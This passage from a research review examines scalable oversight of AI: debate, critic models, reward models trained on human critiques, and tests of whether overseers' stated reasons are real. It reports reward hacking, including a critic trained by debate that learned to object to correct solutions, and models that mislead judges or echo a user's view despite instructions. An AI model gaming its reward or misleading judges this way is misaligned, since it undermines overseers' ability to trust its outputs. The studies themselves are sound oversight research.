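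Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman's team, in which people who could question a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants believed that cross-examining the model had helped, but on the factual questions, those who exchanged more than one round with it were less likely to be right. This may be partly because people had longer conversations about harder questions. The researchers propose that people succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. If so, the benefit came from facts that people knew and the model didn't, and it will shrink as models learn more.

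The models in these two studies are more than three years old, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5, though much newer, also has successors. Stronger models could make debate more useful by catching more of each other's mistakes, or they could make false arguments harder to detect. Khan's team found that people and AI judges became less accurate as a lone consultant became stronger, because they agreed with it more. Debate is meant to prevent this by adding an equally strong opponent, but the experiments described here don't show whether that still works when both debaters know far more than the judge.

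### What judges wrote about their verdicts

These experiments measure verdicts and confidence. In Carro and colleagues' study, the judges chose a statement and gave a number, without giving reasons. Rahman and colleagues had judges write a justification for every final verdict, but their main analysis covers accuracy, changes of mind and confidence. They also sorted the models' arguments by type and found that the models relied mostly on conflicting evidence and seldom on emotional appeals, but this doesn't show how the judges reasoned.

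Reingold and colleagues included an optional question about how the AI's suggestions had helped. Many participants who had seen the second program's dissent wrote that they distrusted the suggestions, which matches that group's lower trust ratings and lower overreliance. A few wrote that they had followed whichever program had highlighted more words. People trying to look good would be unlikely to invent such a poor reason for believing a hotel review is genuine, so these answers may well describe how they actually decided.

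Recchia and colleagues examined judges' reasoning most closely. In their first study, they read the conversations and the judges' written notes for all 72 cases in which the judge was right although the model's original answer had been wrong. Verdicts alone would have made all 72 look like successful oversight. In 40 cases, the judge had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In 20, the model had supported the right answer this time. Six judges had learned nothing useful, one already knew the answer, and one had broken the rules by asking someone else. The other four seemed to have selected the opposite of what they intended, so they were right by accident and their reasons supported the wrong answer.

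The researchers wanted to know how people had succeeded, and did not test whether the reasons in the notes had caused the verdicts. They also left out the notes of people who were wrong, and those people may have described the same methods just as convincingly. The instructions had recommended cross-examining the model and included a sample description of that strategy. People asked to explain their success could have repeated what they had been told works, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants named causes that seemed plausible.

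The conversations provide a partial check on judges' stated reasons. If a judge writes that the model contradicted itself, anyone can look for the contradiction. Finding it shows that she had the reason available, but not that she would have decided differently without it. In a debate, it is harder to establish whether a reason changed the verdict, because every judge has read good arguments for both sides and can cite one for either verdict.

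The verdicts contain some indirect evidence. People gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones after a debate, so something connected with the truth must have influenced at least some of them. It may have been the argument they would have cited, or a vagueness in the false side's statements that they sensed but could not have described.

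## Critiques and written objections as training signals

When people disagree with a model, developers can use only those people's verdicts as training data or also include their written reasons.

### Four ways to train on a disagreement

| What people provide | What training depends on |
|---|---|
| A bare verdict | The verdict |
| A verdict with a written reason | Both, if developers reward the model for matching the reason |
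| A critique that guides a correction | Mainly the reason, because it determines what changes |
| A verdict after a debate | The verdict, which the arguments may have influenced |

The dominant method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), needs only verdicts. People pick the better of two answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict their picks. It scores each answer, and the gap between the scores gives the predicted probability that people prefer one to the other (e is about 2.72):

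probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts about a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. The developers then train the main model to write answers that score highly. The reward model can use any feature that predicts people's choices, including features those people never noticed.

Newer reward models write a critique of both answers before picking one. If developers reward only the pick, a model can easily be right for a bad reason, because there are just two options. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same answers. About 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. In one example, a model picked the better of two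 accounts of the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct. The human reviewer had rejected the other account for its historical errors.

The researchers therefore give a model 0 for a wrong pick, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if its critique also matches the person's main points. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead multiply the score for the pick by a score for the reasons, so a right pick with no matching reason earns nothing. Their reward models beat ones trained on picks alone by 3 and 7 percentage points on two benchmarks, and agreement with people's written reasons rose from 25% to 37%.

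These gains suggest that people's reasons contain useful information. But both methods reward a model for matching the written reason, so a model that identifies a person's real reason gets less reward if the person wrote down a different one. Wang, Liu and colleagues also had a language model split each comment into specific points and drop general, subjective remarks. This makes comments easier to compare, but it could remove "this sounds too sure of itself" and keep a more concrete reason that mattered less.

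Written reasons are expensive to collect, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, made a small number go further. They had 12,000 comparisons with written critiques and 48,000 with only a verdict. A helper model learned from the critiques to write a checklist of points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. A second helper compared the reward model's critiques with these checklists and scored them:

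score = 2 × covered / (2 × covered + missing + 2 × wrong)

A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The method outperformed its competitors on seven benchmarks. However, if people habitually write one reason in place of another, the substituted reason could end up on checklists for answers nobody commented on.

All three teams took their human critiques from *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset with more than 7,000 contributors, so their results are not independent evidence that written reasons help. The dataset also includes models' answers that one group of people edited to follow feedback written by a separate group. An editor working only from the feedback will probably leave in anything its writer disliked but didn't mention.

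In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much the quality of critiques matters. A model drafted a description of a video, an expert wrote what was wrong and how to fix it, and the model rewrote the description. The expert revised the critique until the new description was accurate. The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to damage the critiques in various ways and trained models on the damaged versions.

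| Critiques used in training | Similarity to reference descriptions | Picked the better description |
|---|---|---|
| Expert critiques, with a second check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Expert critiques, without the second check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Said what was wrong but not how to fix it | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Left out a necessary correction | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Contained a false point | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Written by a model that hadn't seen the video | 10.9 | 44.5% |

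False points left the model slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so a critique's soundness matters. Its faithfulness to the expert's actual reasoning matters less directly, because a real flaw is worth correcting however she noticed it. But if she objected for a different reason and left it out, her critique is incomplete, and incomplete critiques did almost as much damage as false ones.

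### One hundred rejected answers

In an invented example, an overseer compares 100 pairs of answers to medical questions and rejects one answer in each pair because it presents an uncertain conclusion as settled. But missing references are easier to point to, so in 70 cases she writes "no sources" as her objection. In the other 30 she writes "too certain". Those 70 answers do lack sources, and the other 30 rejected answers have them. Of the 100 answers she preferred, 60 also lack sources.

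A reward model trained on her verdicts has good evidence of what she dislikes:

share of overconfident answers she rejected = 100 / 100 = 100%

share of answers without sources she rejected = 70 / (70 + 60) ≈ 54%

Overconfidence predicts her verdict perfectly, while missing sources barely predict it. The model should learn to avoid overconfidence, although she named it in only 30 comments.

This works only because many of the answers she preferred also lacked sources. If all her preferred answers had sources, a reward model that penalised missing sources would judge 70 pairs correctly and could guess on the other 30, for an accuracy of about 85%. The developers might not notice that it had learned the wrong criterion.

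Training on her objections gives worse results. Editors who follow her comments add sources to 70 answers and soften the claims in 30. The 70 answers are still overconfident, and the added sources may make them more convincing. If she sees them again, she will presumably reject them and write a new objection.

Rewarding a model for matching her reasons has a similar effect. Suppose two reward models always pick the answer she prefers, but one always writes "no sources" and the other always writes "too certain". With a bonus of 1 for a matching reason, their average rewards are:

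always "no sources" = 1 + 0.70 = 1.70

always "too certain" = 1 + 0.30 = 1.30

If the developers multiply the two scores instead, the averages are 0.70 and 0.30. Either way, they reward the model more for repeating her usual objection than for stating her real reason.

Training on written reasons can work better than training on verdicts, because people's verdicts reflect their real grounds even when those are bad, while their written reasons are limited to what they are willing and able to defend. If a reviewer rejected 100 answers because they used British spelling but criticized their sources in her comments, a model trained on her verdicts would learn to avoid British spelling. Her comments would not give her real reason, but they would still teach the model something useful.

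A small study suggests that, in practice, verdicts do not always match the written reasons given for them. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a test in which an AI read four reviews of a conference paper and inferred the rating each implied. It inferred 6, 8, 6 and 8, but the reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The first two reviewers may have left out their most serious objections, or the AI may have interpreted their reviews too favorably.

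### When a model lists the flaws

In the cases so far, people had to find the flaws themselves. *Critique-based oversight* gives that job to a model:

1. A model reads a question and an answer and lists possible flaws, often quoting the passage each one concerns.
2. A person accepts, rejects or rewords each point, and adds any the model missed.
3. She scores the answer with the corrected list in mind.
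4. Developers use the scores to train the model that wrote the answer. They can also use people's ratings of the critiques to train the critic.

For the payment code, the critic might list a retry loop with no limit, a missing test for a bank server that stays down, and an unclear variable name. The reviewer checks the settings file and rejects the first point. She accepts the second, dismisses the third as trivial, and adds that the code logs card numbers. Her low score then depends on both the critic's reasons and her own.

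Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, were among the first to test the approach. They asked people to find flaws in summaries of long texts, with or without eight critiques from a model. People found flaws in 54% of model-written summaries without the critiques and 78% with them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. When the researchers had asked a writer to hide a flaw in a summary, readers found it 27% of the time without critiques and 45% with them.

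The people who wrote these misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when readers had help from the critic and 73% when they did not. The critic led readers to submit more critiques overall, both valid and false. With its help, they made 0.96 valid critiques per summary instead of 0.62, which implies about 0.39 false ones instead of 0.23.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into a model's code, described each bug, and then ranked critiques of the code. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these rankings. It caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone.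 They made false or trivial points more often than contractors alone, but less often than CriticGPT alone.

CriticGPT also examined answers that contractors had rated "flawless" in ChatGPT's training data. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique and found a serious flaw 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the critic had selected the suspicious answers and its critiques may have led some contractors to give low ratings. The researchers also didn't test whether a model trained with the critic's help wrote better code.

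By late 2025 this kind of oversight was in everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated review as one of several checks, alongside monitoring a model's chain of thought and actions. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviews every internal code change at OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. ZenML's summary of OpenAI's account, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), adds that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments. OpenAI tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some bugs.

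Neither figure measures how many of the flaws were real. An author may change working code because that is easier than arguing, or ignore a real bug because of a deadline. Trębacz also lists overreliance by developers among the new risks.

Reports from scientific peer review are similarly mixed. In a trial at a large AI conference, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), participants praised the AI reviews for catching technical errors that people had missed, but complained of nitpicking and misreadings.

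### Whose reason is it?

Suppose the reviewer accepts the critic's point about the missing test, checks that no such test exists, and rejects a change she would otherwise have approved. Her written reason, the missing test, is then faithful because it is why she rejected the change, even though the critic raised it first.

The objection "no test covers this" would be a rationalization if the reviewer had already decided to reject the change and picked the most respectable item on the critic's list. She might instead accept the point without checking it because the critic is usually right. Her real reason would then be her trust in the critic, and her objection would only repeat the critique.

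The records make these cases hard to tell apart. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, people edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used, which could mean the critiques were good or that nobody looked closely. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often deleted the critic's comments, which shows they weren't accepting everything, but less often reworded them or added their own.

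*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collects comments from scientists who evaluated AI reviews. The comments range from informed confirmation to bare approval. One scientist confirmed a claim about an earlier paper because they had written that paper. Another wrote "Good catch", which doesn't show whether the scientist had checked the point or just found it plausible.

Borrowing also makes overseers' judgments less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, four people rated one paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers' ratings ranged from 3 to 8. With four raters and one paper, this is only suggestive, but we would expect it if they all relied on the same reasons. A developer who counted the ratings as four independent opinions would overestimate the strength of the evidence.

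If people adopt a critic's mistakes, those mistakes enter the training data as human feedback. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics may remove some human biases and introduce new ones. Recording which points came from the critic would at least let developers look for mistakes that people regularly accept.

### Defending a preference that someone swapped

People can also write reasons that don't fit their own verdicts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the choice-blindness trick to the kind of comparison used to train reward models. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For half of the pairs, they then saw one answer on a new page and were asked to justify choosing it. Four times per person, that answer was the one they had rejected.

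Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. The reasons they gave in the other 182 cases were less uniform than that figure suggests:

- In 42 cases, the reason described the answer on the page, which they had rejected.
- In 69 cases, it described the answer they had really chosen.
- In 71 cases, it was too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it".

Only 23% of the unnoticed swaps led to a clear defence of the wrong answer. More often, people seem to have remembered something about the answer they chose, and the reasons they gave may well include their real ones. Language models did most of the sorting, and Wu notes that more human checking would make it more reliable.

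The swaps are weak evidence for Wu's claim that the preferences behind RLHF are less stable than developers assume, because they came after the choice, when an ordinary system would already have stored the right verdict. They are more worrying for training that uses reasons, since 42 records would combine a verdict for one answer with praise for the other. The workers may also have cared little about their choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance.

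In a separate simulation, Wu trained reward models on data with some verdicts flipped at random. Flipping 10% of them lowered a small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Flipping about 16% halved the average gap between the small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while a larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Because these errors were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how many real verdicts are wrong.

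AI judges can be fooled in a similar way. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Some were much easier to fool when only their choice remained. DeepSeek-R1, for example, accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5% with its reasoning present. Some models apparently detected the switch by checking their written reasons, so a written reason can at least help a judge keep track of its verdict.

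### Training by debate

When developers train a model with debate, the judge's verdict determines the reward, so an argument affects the reward only if it changes the verdict. Training requires so many verdicts that the judge is usually an AI model, often one weaker than the model it judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested whether a critic helps a weak judge. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge heard only the solver's defence. The critic made the judge clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones in three of five model pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

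In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims, with signs of checking in 91% to 100% of correct verdicts. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and adding it reduced signs of checking from 61–82% of correct verdicts to 16–53%. These judges treated the critic's opinion as testimony, like a reviewer who accepts a listed flaw because the critic is usually right. Five pairs are too few to show whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking mattered more.

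A single critique brought almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. But the researchers didn't train a model on the resulting verdicts, and better labels don't guarantee a better model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found in a controlled study that models can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns more reward this way without doing the task better.

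Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate prevents reward hacking. They trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the debate version, the trained model wrote a solution and then, as critic, attacked it. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solution, for example, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

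Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy began to fall. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points. Developers without correct answers to compare with can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

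The critic's behaviour is less reassuring, because it often conceded early in training that a solution was right but rarely did by the end. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward whenever the judge rejected one. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, and others quibbled about the wording of the problem. It seemed to look for the best available reason to reject every solution. Such objections can be sound, and they evidently helped the judge, but the critic would have objected to a correct solution too.

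Without a word limit, the critic soon won on almost every problem, so the researchers capped critiques at 150 words or fewer. This limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. They also mention a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly misled the judge.

Mathematics is a favourable test because every answer is right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones when a task involves values or taste.

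## Tests that separate a real ground from a rationalization

A code reviewer may reject a change and comment that its retry loop has no upper limit. The comment would read the same whether the missing limit made her reject the change or she found it afterwards. To learn which happened, her team has to compare the comment with something else, such as a verdict she recorded earlier or her verdict once the loop has a limit. Five tests make such comparisons, and each can mislead in a different way.

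### Recording a verdict before the model answers

In a commit-first test, the reviewer reads the code without seeing the model's answer. She records whether she would approve the change, how sure she is, and her deciding reason. The software locks this record and shows her the model's verdict and reasoning. She then gives a final verdict and comment.

If a reviewer rejects a change and cites a missing limit both before and after reading the model's reasoning, she can't have borrowed the objection from the model. If she rejects it both times but cites the limit only in her second record, the limit did not cause her first rejection, though it may be a real reason for her final one. If she switches from "approve" to "reject", a faithful comment should mention something she noticed between the two records.

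The reviewer has to record her own estimate before she sees the model's, because she can't reconstruct it later. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, imagine asking a clinician who has found signs of cancer with an AI's help to forget what she saw and judge the image again without the AI. Likewise, the reviewer who settled on 45% with the model's estimate on the screen can't recover the 30% she would have reached alone.

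Matching records can still be misleading. If the reviewer turned against the change when she saw the tool's name, she may have found the loop before writing her first record and then cited it in both. The test rules out reasons she took from the model, but not reasons she invented herself. Hiding the tool's name until she has committed to a judgment would remove one source of bias.

### Whether judging first improves the verdict

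A commit-first test also changes how people work, so a team needs to know whether it makes their verdicts better or worse. Reading order matters in some settings. In *First Impressions* (2026), people rated products after reading an AI summary and user reviews. The AI summary influenced ratings more when people read it first, while user reviews had about the same influence in either position.

The most favourable evidence comes from medicine. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin and colleagues had physicians think aloud as they diagnosed patients. Some received AI advice with the clinical information, some received it after making an initial diagnosis, and some received none. Physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the advice were the most accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy best. Those without advice did worst on both measures.

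Physicians who diagnosed first also studied the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling right advice from wrong, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Their initial diagnosis seems to have given them something to check the advice against rather than something to defend.

*Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they made their own judgment before seeing it. But it also cites an experiment in which making a provisional prediction brought only marginal gains, and another that detected no difference between judging before and after seeing the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an experiment in which people predicted a risk before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. It concludes that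 deciding first can improve how people rely on the AI, but doesn't necessarily help them recognise when the AI is the better judge.

In one trial, by contrast, doctors scored somewhat higher when they saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's and 82% after. The three-point difference in final scores could easily be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

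GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so a doctor who moved towards its answer usually improved her score. Judging first is probably more useful when the overseer is more reliable than the model or has information the model lacks. It also makes it easier to learn her reasons, even if her verdicts don't improve.

In the same trial, when GPT-4 read the doctor's opinion before answering, its supposedly independent list contained all three of her diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. This happened despite instructions to disregard her opinion. A team that records the reviewer's verdict first should therefore hide it from the model until the model has answered. Otherwise the model may agree with her, and she may take its agreement as independent support.

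### Knowledge that drops out of the second verdict

Recording a verdict first doesn't guarantee that a person will keep using what she knew. Participants in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment gave a first decision on every candidate, but those who saw the model's reasoning relied less on the score that only participants had. Pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study moved towards the AI's estimates even though they had judged the same images two weeks earlier.

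*Does AI Crowd Out Context?* found that when radiologists read chest X-rays without AI, a patient's clinical history improved their assessments most in the cases where it was most informative. When an AI prediction appeared beside the history, this pattern reversed. A good AI reading of the image leaves less for the history to add, but the loss was about 2.6 times what the researchers calculated to be justified. The radiologists stayed active but looked less at the history. A record made before the AI's prediction appeared would show whether a radiologist had relied on the history by then, which her final report might not mention.

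Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong argue in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. This would explain how a person can remember such knowledge and still give it too little weight in her final prediction.

Suppose the reviewer averages her estimate with the model's, giving each equal weight. The model's estimate of the chance that a change will fail is 30%, but hers is 90% because she knows the bank will shut down its server for a weekend. The average is 60%, which wastes much of what she knows. For another change, the model's estimate is again 30%, and hers is 50%, based on a vague feeling. The average is 40%, although she may have had no good reason to adjust the model's estimate.

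In their first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products, and this habit raised the error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which information the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. In a third, the researchers discouraged averaging and encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which cut the error by 34%.

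*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* suggests that an organisation ask a person how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that only the person has, instead of asking for a full forecast. The paper proves, for simplified models, that this produces more accurate predictions because people's own forecasts contain random error.

For the reviewer, the answer might be "bank shutdown, add 60 points". This ties her reason to a specific adjustment, which her team can compare with what she does on changes the shutdown won't affect. But the question works only for disagreements over facts the model lacks. If she thinks the model has misread code it was given, she has no private information to report and needs another way to object.

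### Fixing the flaw and asking again

The repair test follows from the definition of a real ground. The team fixes the flaw the reviewer named, leaves everything else alone, and asks her for a new verdict. If the loop's missing limit caused her rejection, she should now approve the change, or at least reject it less firmly.

The test also needs a comparison group, because people sometimes change their verdicts for no particular reason. For example, a team could take 200 rejected changes, each with one stated flaw, and randomly split them into two groups of 100. It would fix the stated flaw in one group, and in the other leave that flaw and fix something irrelevant, such as a misspelled comment. The reviewers would then judge all 200 again.

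| | Verdicts that reverse | Verdicts that stay |
|---|---|---|
| Team fixes the stated flaw | 60 | 40 |
| Team fixes something irrelevant | 25 | 75 |

effect of fixing the stated flaw = 60% − 25% = 35 percentage points

About 25 of the 60 reversals would probably have happened anyway, because reviewers are inconsistent or like to see any revision. The other 35 are attributable to the stated ground. With groups of this size, sampling error alone gives that 35 a plausible range of about 22 to 48.

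The figure describes the group, so it doesn't identify which 35 objections were faithful. The 40 unchanged verdicts aren't all rationalizations, either. A reviewer with a second sufficient reason, such as the card numbers in the log file, would still reject the code after the team fixed the loop. The team can reduce this problem by asking the reviewer for every flaw that would be enough on its own to reject the code, fixing all of them, and then putting one back. It should also record her confidence, since a fix may make her less sure of her rejection without reversing it.

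A more serious problem is that people may feel bound to accept work once someone has met their objection. A reviewer who wrote that the loop had no limit, and now sees a limit, may think it unfair to refuse again. She approves, although the limit never mattered to her. Subtracting the 25 doesn't remove this effect, because a corrected spelling mistake creates no such obligation. In principle, obligation could account for all 35 points.

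The team can reduce this pressure by waiting several weeks and then showing her the repaired change among other work, without her old comment or any sign that it is a revision. If she doesn't recognise it, she won't feel bound by what she said before. The team should delay and present the changes with irrelevant fixes in the same way, so that forgetting and shifting standards affect both groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 45 verdicts now reverse after the stated fix and 25 after the irrelevant one. The effect has fallen from 35 points to 20, and obligation may explain the 15-point difference.

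Something other than obligation could also explain the fall. A reviewer may have started with a vague impression, found the missing limit, and then made it her reason for rejecting the code. If asked the same day, she approves the repaired code because the limit really had become her reason. Weeks later she has forgotten the limit, the vague impression returns, and she rejects the change. The delayed test is therefore better evidence of what first moved her, and the immediate test is better evidence of the basis for the verdict she submitted. Some reviewers will also recognise the code, so the team should ask them afterwards whether they did.

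### A repaired paper and its reviewers

The closest experiment to a repair test involved scientific reviewers rather than people overseeing AI. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 computer science researchers to review a fake paper about a tool for online shops. Half saw an animated chart in which the tool raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 out of 5. The other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the score reached only 2.23. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working chart, and let them revise.

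The technical fault was useful because nobody could blame the fake paper's authors for a chart that failed to load. In ordinary work, a reviewer who sees an author fix an endless loop may reasonably suspect other mistakes and stay cautious. If she still refuses to approve the work, her refusal doesn't show that the loop was a false reason.

| Average score | Frozen chart | After the repair | Working chart from the start |
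|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Quality of the evidence (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen the working chart all along, so Liu and colleagues found no evidence that reviewers clung to their first scores. The study's estimate is imprecise, though, because scores varied more than expected. The reviewers also worked privately and might have defended their positions harder in front of colleagues or the paper's authors.

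Only 15 of the 54 reviewers who saw the repair changed their overall score. The results may not have mattered much to most reviewers, since people who saw the strong results from the start gave only slightly higher overall scores. The few changes therefore don't by themselves show that reviewers were stubborn, or that weak results had never been their real complaint. For the quality of the evidence, 31 reviewers rewrote their comment but only 22 changed their score. At least nine therefore gave a new explanation for the same score, although a four-point scale leaves little room to record small changes of mind.

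A team could include a comparison group like the one in Liu and colleagues' study that saw the working chart from the start. Here, those newcomers would see only the repaired code. If reviewers who first saw a faulty version approve the repaired code more often than newcomers do, they may feel obliged to accept it. If they approve it less often, they may be clinging to their first verdict or have lost trust in the author. Liu and colleagues did not set out to test this feeling of obligation, so how strong it is in oversight remains unknown.

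Repair is also harder for some kinds of work than for others. A programmer can add a limit to a loop and change nothing else, but an editor who softens an overconfident medical answer will probably also change its length and tone. If the overseer then accepts the revised answer, any of these changes may be the reason.

### Letting a stranger predict the next verdicts

If a reviewer's stated reasons are her real ones, someone who knows them should be able to predict her next decisions. To test this, the team gives a stranger her past comments and a set of new changes, and asks which ones she will reject. A second stranger makes the same predictions knowing only how often she rejects work. If she rejects 60 of 100 new changes, the second stranger can be right 60% of the time by always predicting a rejection. If the first is right 75% of the time, the comments have improved accuracy by 15 percentage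 points.

This counts in favour of faithfulness, but comments can predict verdicts they didn't cause. If a reviewer actually rejects changes because they are long, and long changes often contain unlimited loops, her comments about loops will still predict her rejections quite well. The new cases should therefore include some long changes whose loops have limits and some short changes with unlimited loops.

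In the earlier invented example, an overseer rejected medical answers for overconfidence but usually wrote "no sources". A stranger who read her comments would expect her to accept an overconfident answer with plenty of sources, but she would reject it.

A poor prediction can also mislead, because the test favours reasons that are easy to pass on. A reviewer may reject work because it "looks careless", but a stranger who can't recognise carelessness as she does can't use that reason to predict her decisions.

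Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ran a related test with a computer program in place of the stranger. About 900 people each made 20 choices, either between films or between actions in moral dilemmas. After each choice, some participants saw what the program had inferred about them, such as a liking for emotional films. They could confirm or remove each inference, or adjust it on a five-level scale. The researchers then checked whether these edits helped the program predict choices it had not learned from.

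| Change in accuracy compared with using choices alone | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Participants confirmed or removed inferences | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Participants adjusted inferences on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

People's reports about themselves therefore usually contained information that their choices alone had not yet revealed. But in all four cases, participants preferred the summaries that used their edits, including the case where the edits did not improve accuracy. An overseer's agreement with a list of her supposed reasons does not show that the list is right.

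### Comparing claimed weights with fitted ones

The prediction test needs a reader, but a team with several hundred of the reviewer's verdicts can also make the comparison statistically, as Morris and colleagues did with choices between homes. The reviewer rates how much she cares about features such as passing tests and limits on loops, and the team compares her ratings with the weights that best fit her verdicts. Her reports are faithful as a general account of how she judges if her ratings match the fitted weights and no feature she left out has a large weight.

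Choosing the features is the hardest part. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that options can differ in thousands of ways and that many explanations will fit the same choices. Picking Brown University over Penn State fits both a preference for small classes and a preference for names early in the alphabet, though the first is probably the real reason. The researchers therefore limit their program to a short list of plausible features that a language model named. Its predictions were 8.1 points better for dilemmas and 6.8 points better for films than with an equally short list of arbitrary features.

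Listing only sensible features works well for predicting choices but can miss rationalization, because the influences people fail to report are often implausible. Such a list would have left out the position of the stockings. A team should also include features that nobody would defend as reasons, such as the tool's name, the length of the change and the time of day. It can also show each change under a randomly chosen tool name. If the name then affects the reviewer's verdicts, the reason can't be that one tool writes worse code.

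AI answers may be especially hard to describe with a short list of named features. Fifteen features, including conciseness, structure and depth, captured about 6% of the variation between AI responses in the program's internal representation. Lists of ten or fifteen captured 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test the AI-response features on people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

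Even perfect agreement describes only her general habits, so it can't show that any one comment is faithful.

### Returning the objection under another name

In a relabelling test, the team waits until the reviewer has probably forgotten a comment, then tells her a colleague wrote it and asks whether it justifies rejecting the change. Trouche and colleagues used relabelling with logic problems, and more than half of the people who didn't notice that the argument was their own rejected it.

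If she still finds the objection sufficient, it may have moved her in the first place. If she now calls it weak, she may have accepted it earlier only because it supported a verdict she already held. But the test mainly measures whether the objection withstands her own criticism, which is closer to soundness than to faithfulness. She may endorse a sound reason that never influenced her, or reject one that did because she has since opened the settings file and seen that the loop stops after five attempts.

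People also discount what others tell them, so she may be harsher on any comment with a colleague's name on it. The team should mix in real comments by colleagues and see whether she treats her own comments differently from theirs when the two are equally good.

In the closest experiment with people judging AI output, Wu swapped workers' preferred answers, although he changed the answer and not the author of the reason. Nine workers who had objected to none of the swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. A reviewer who says nothing may likewise have recognised her own comment, so the team has to ask her whether she did before interpreting her answer.

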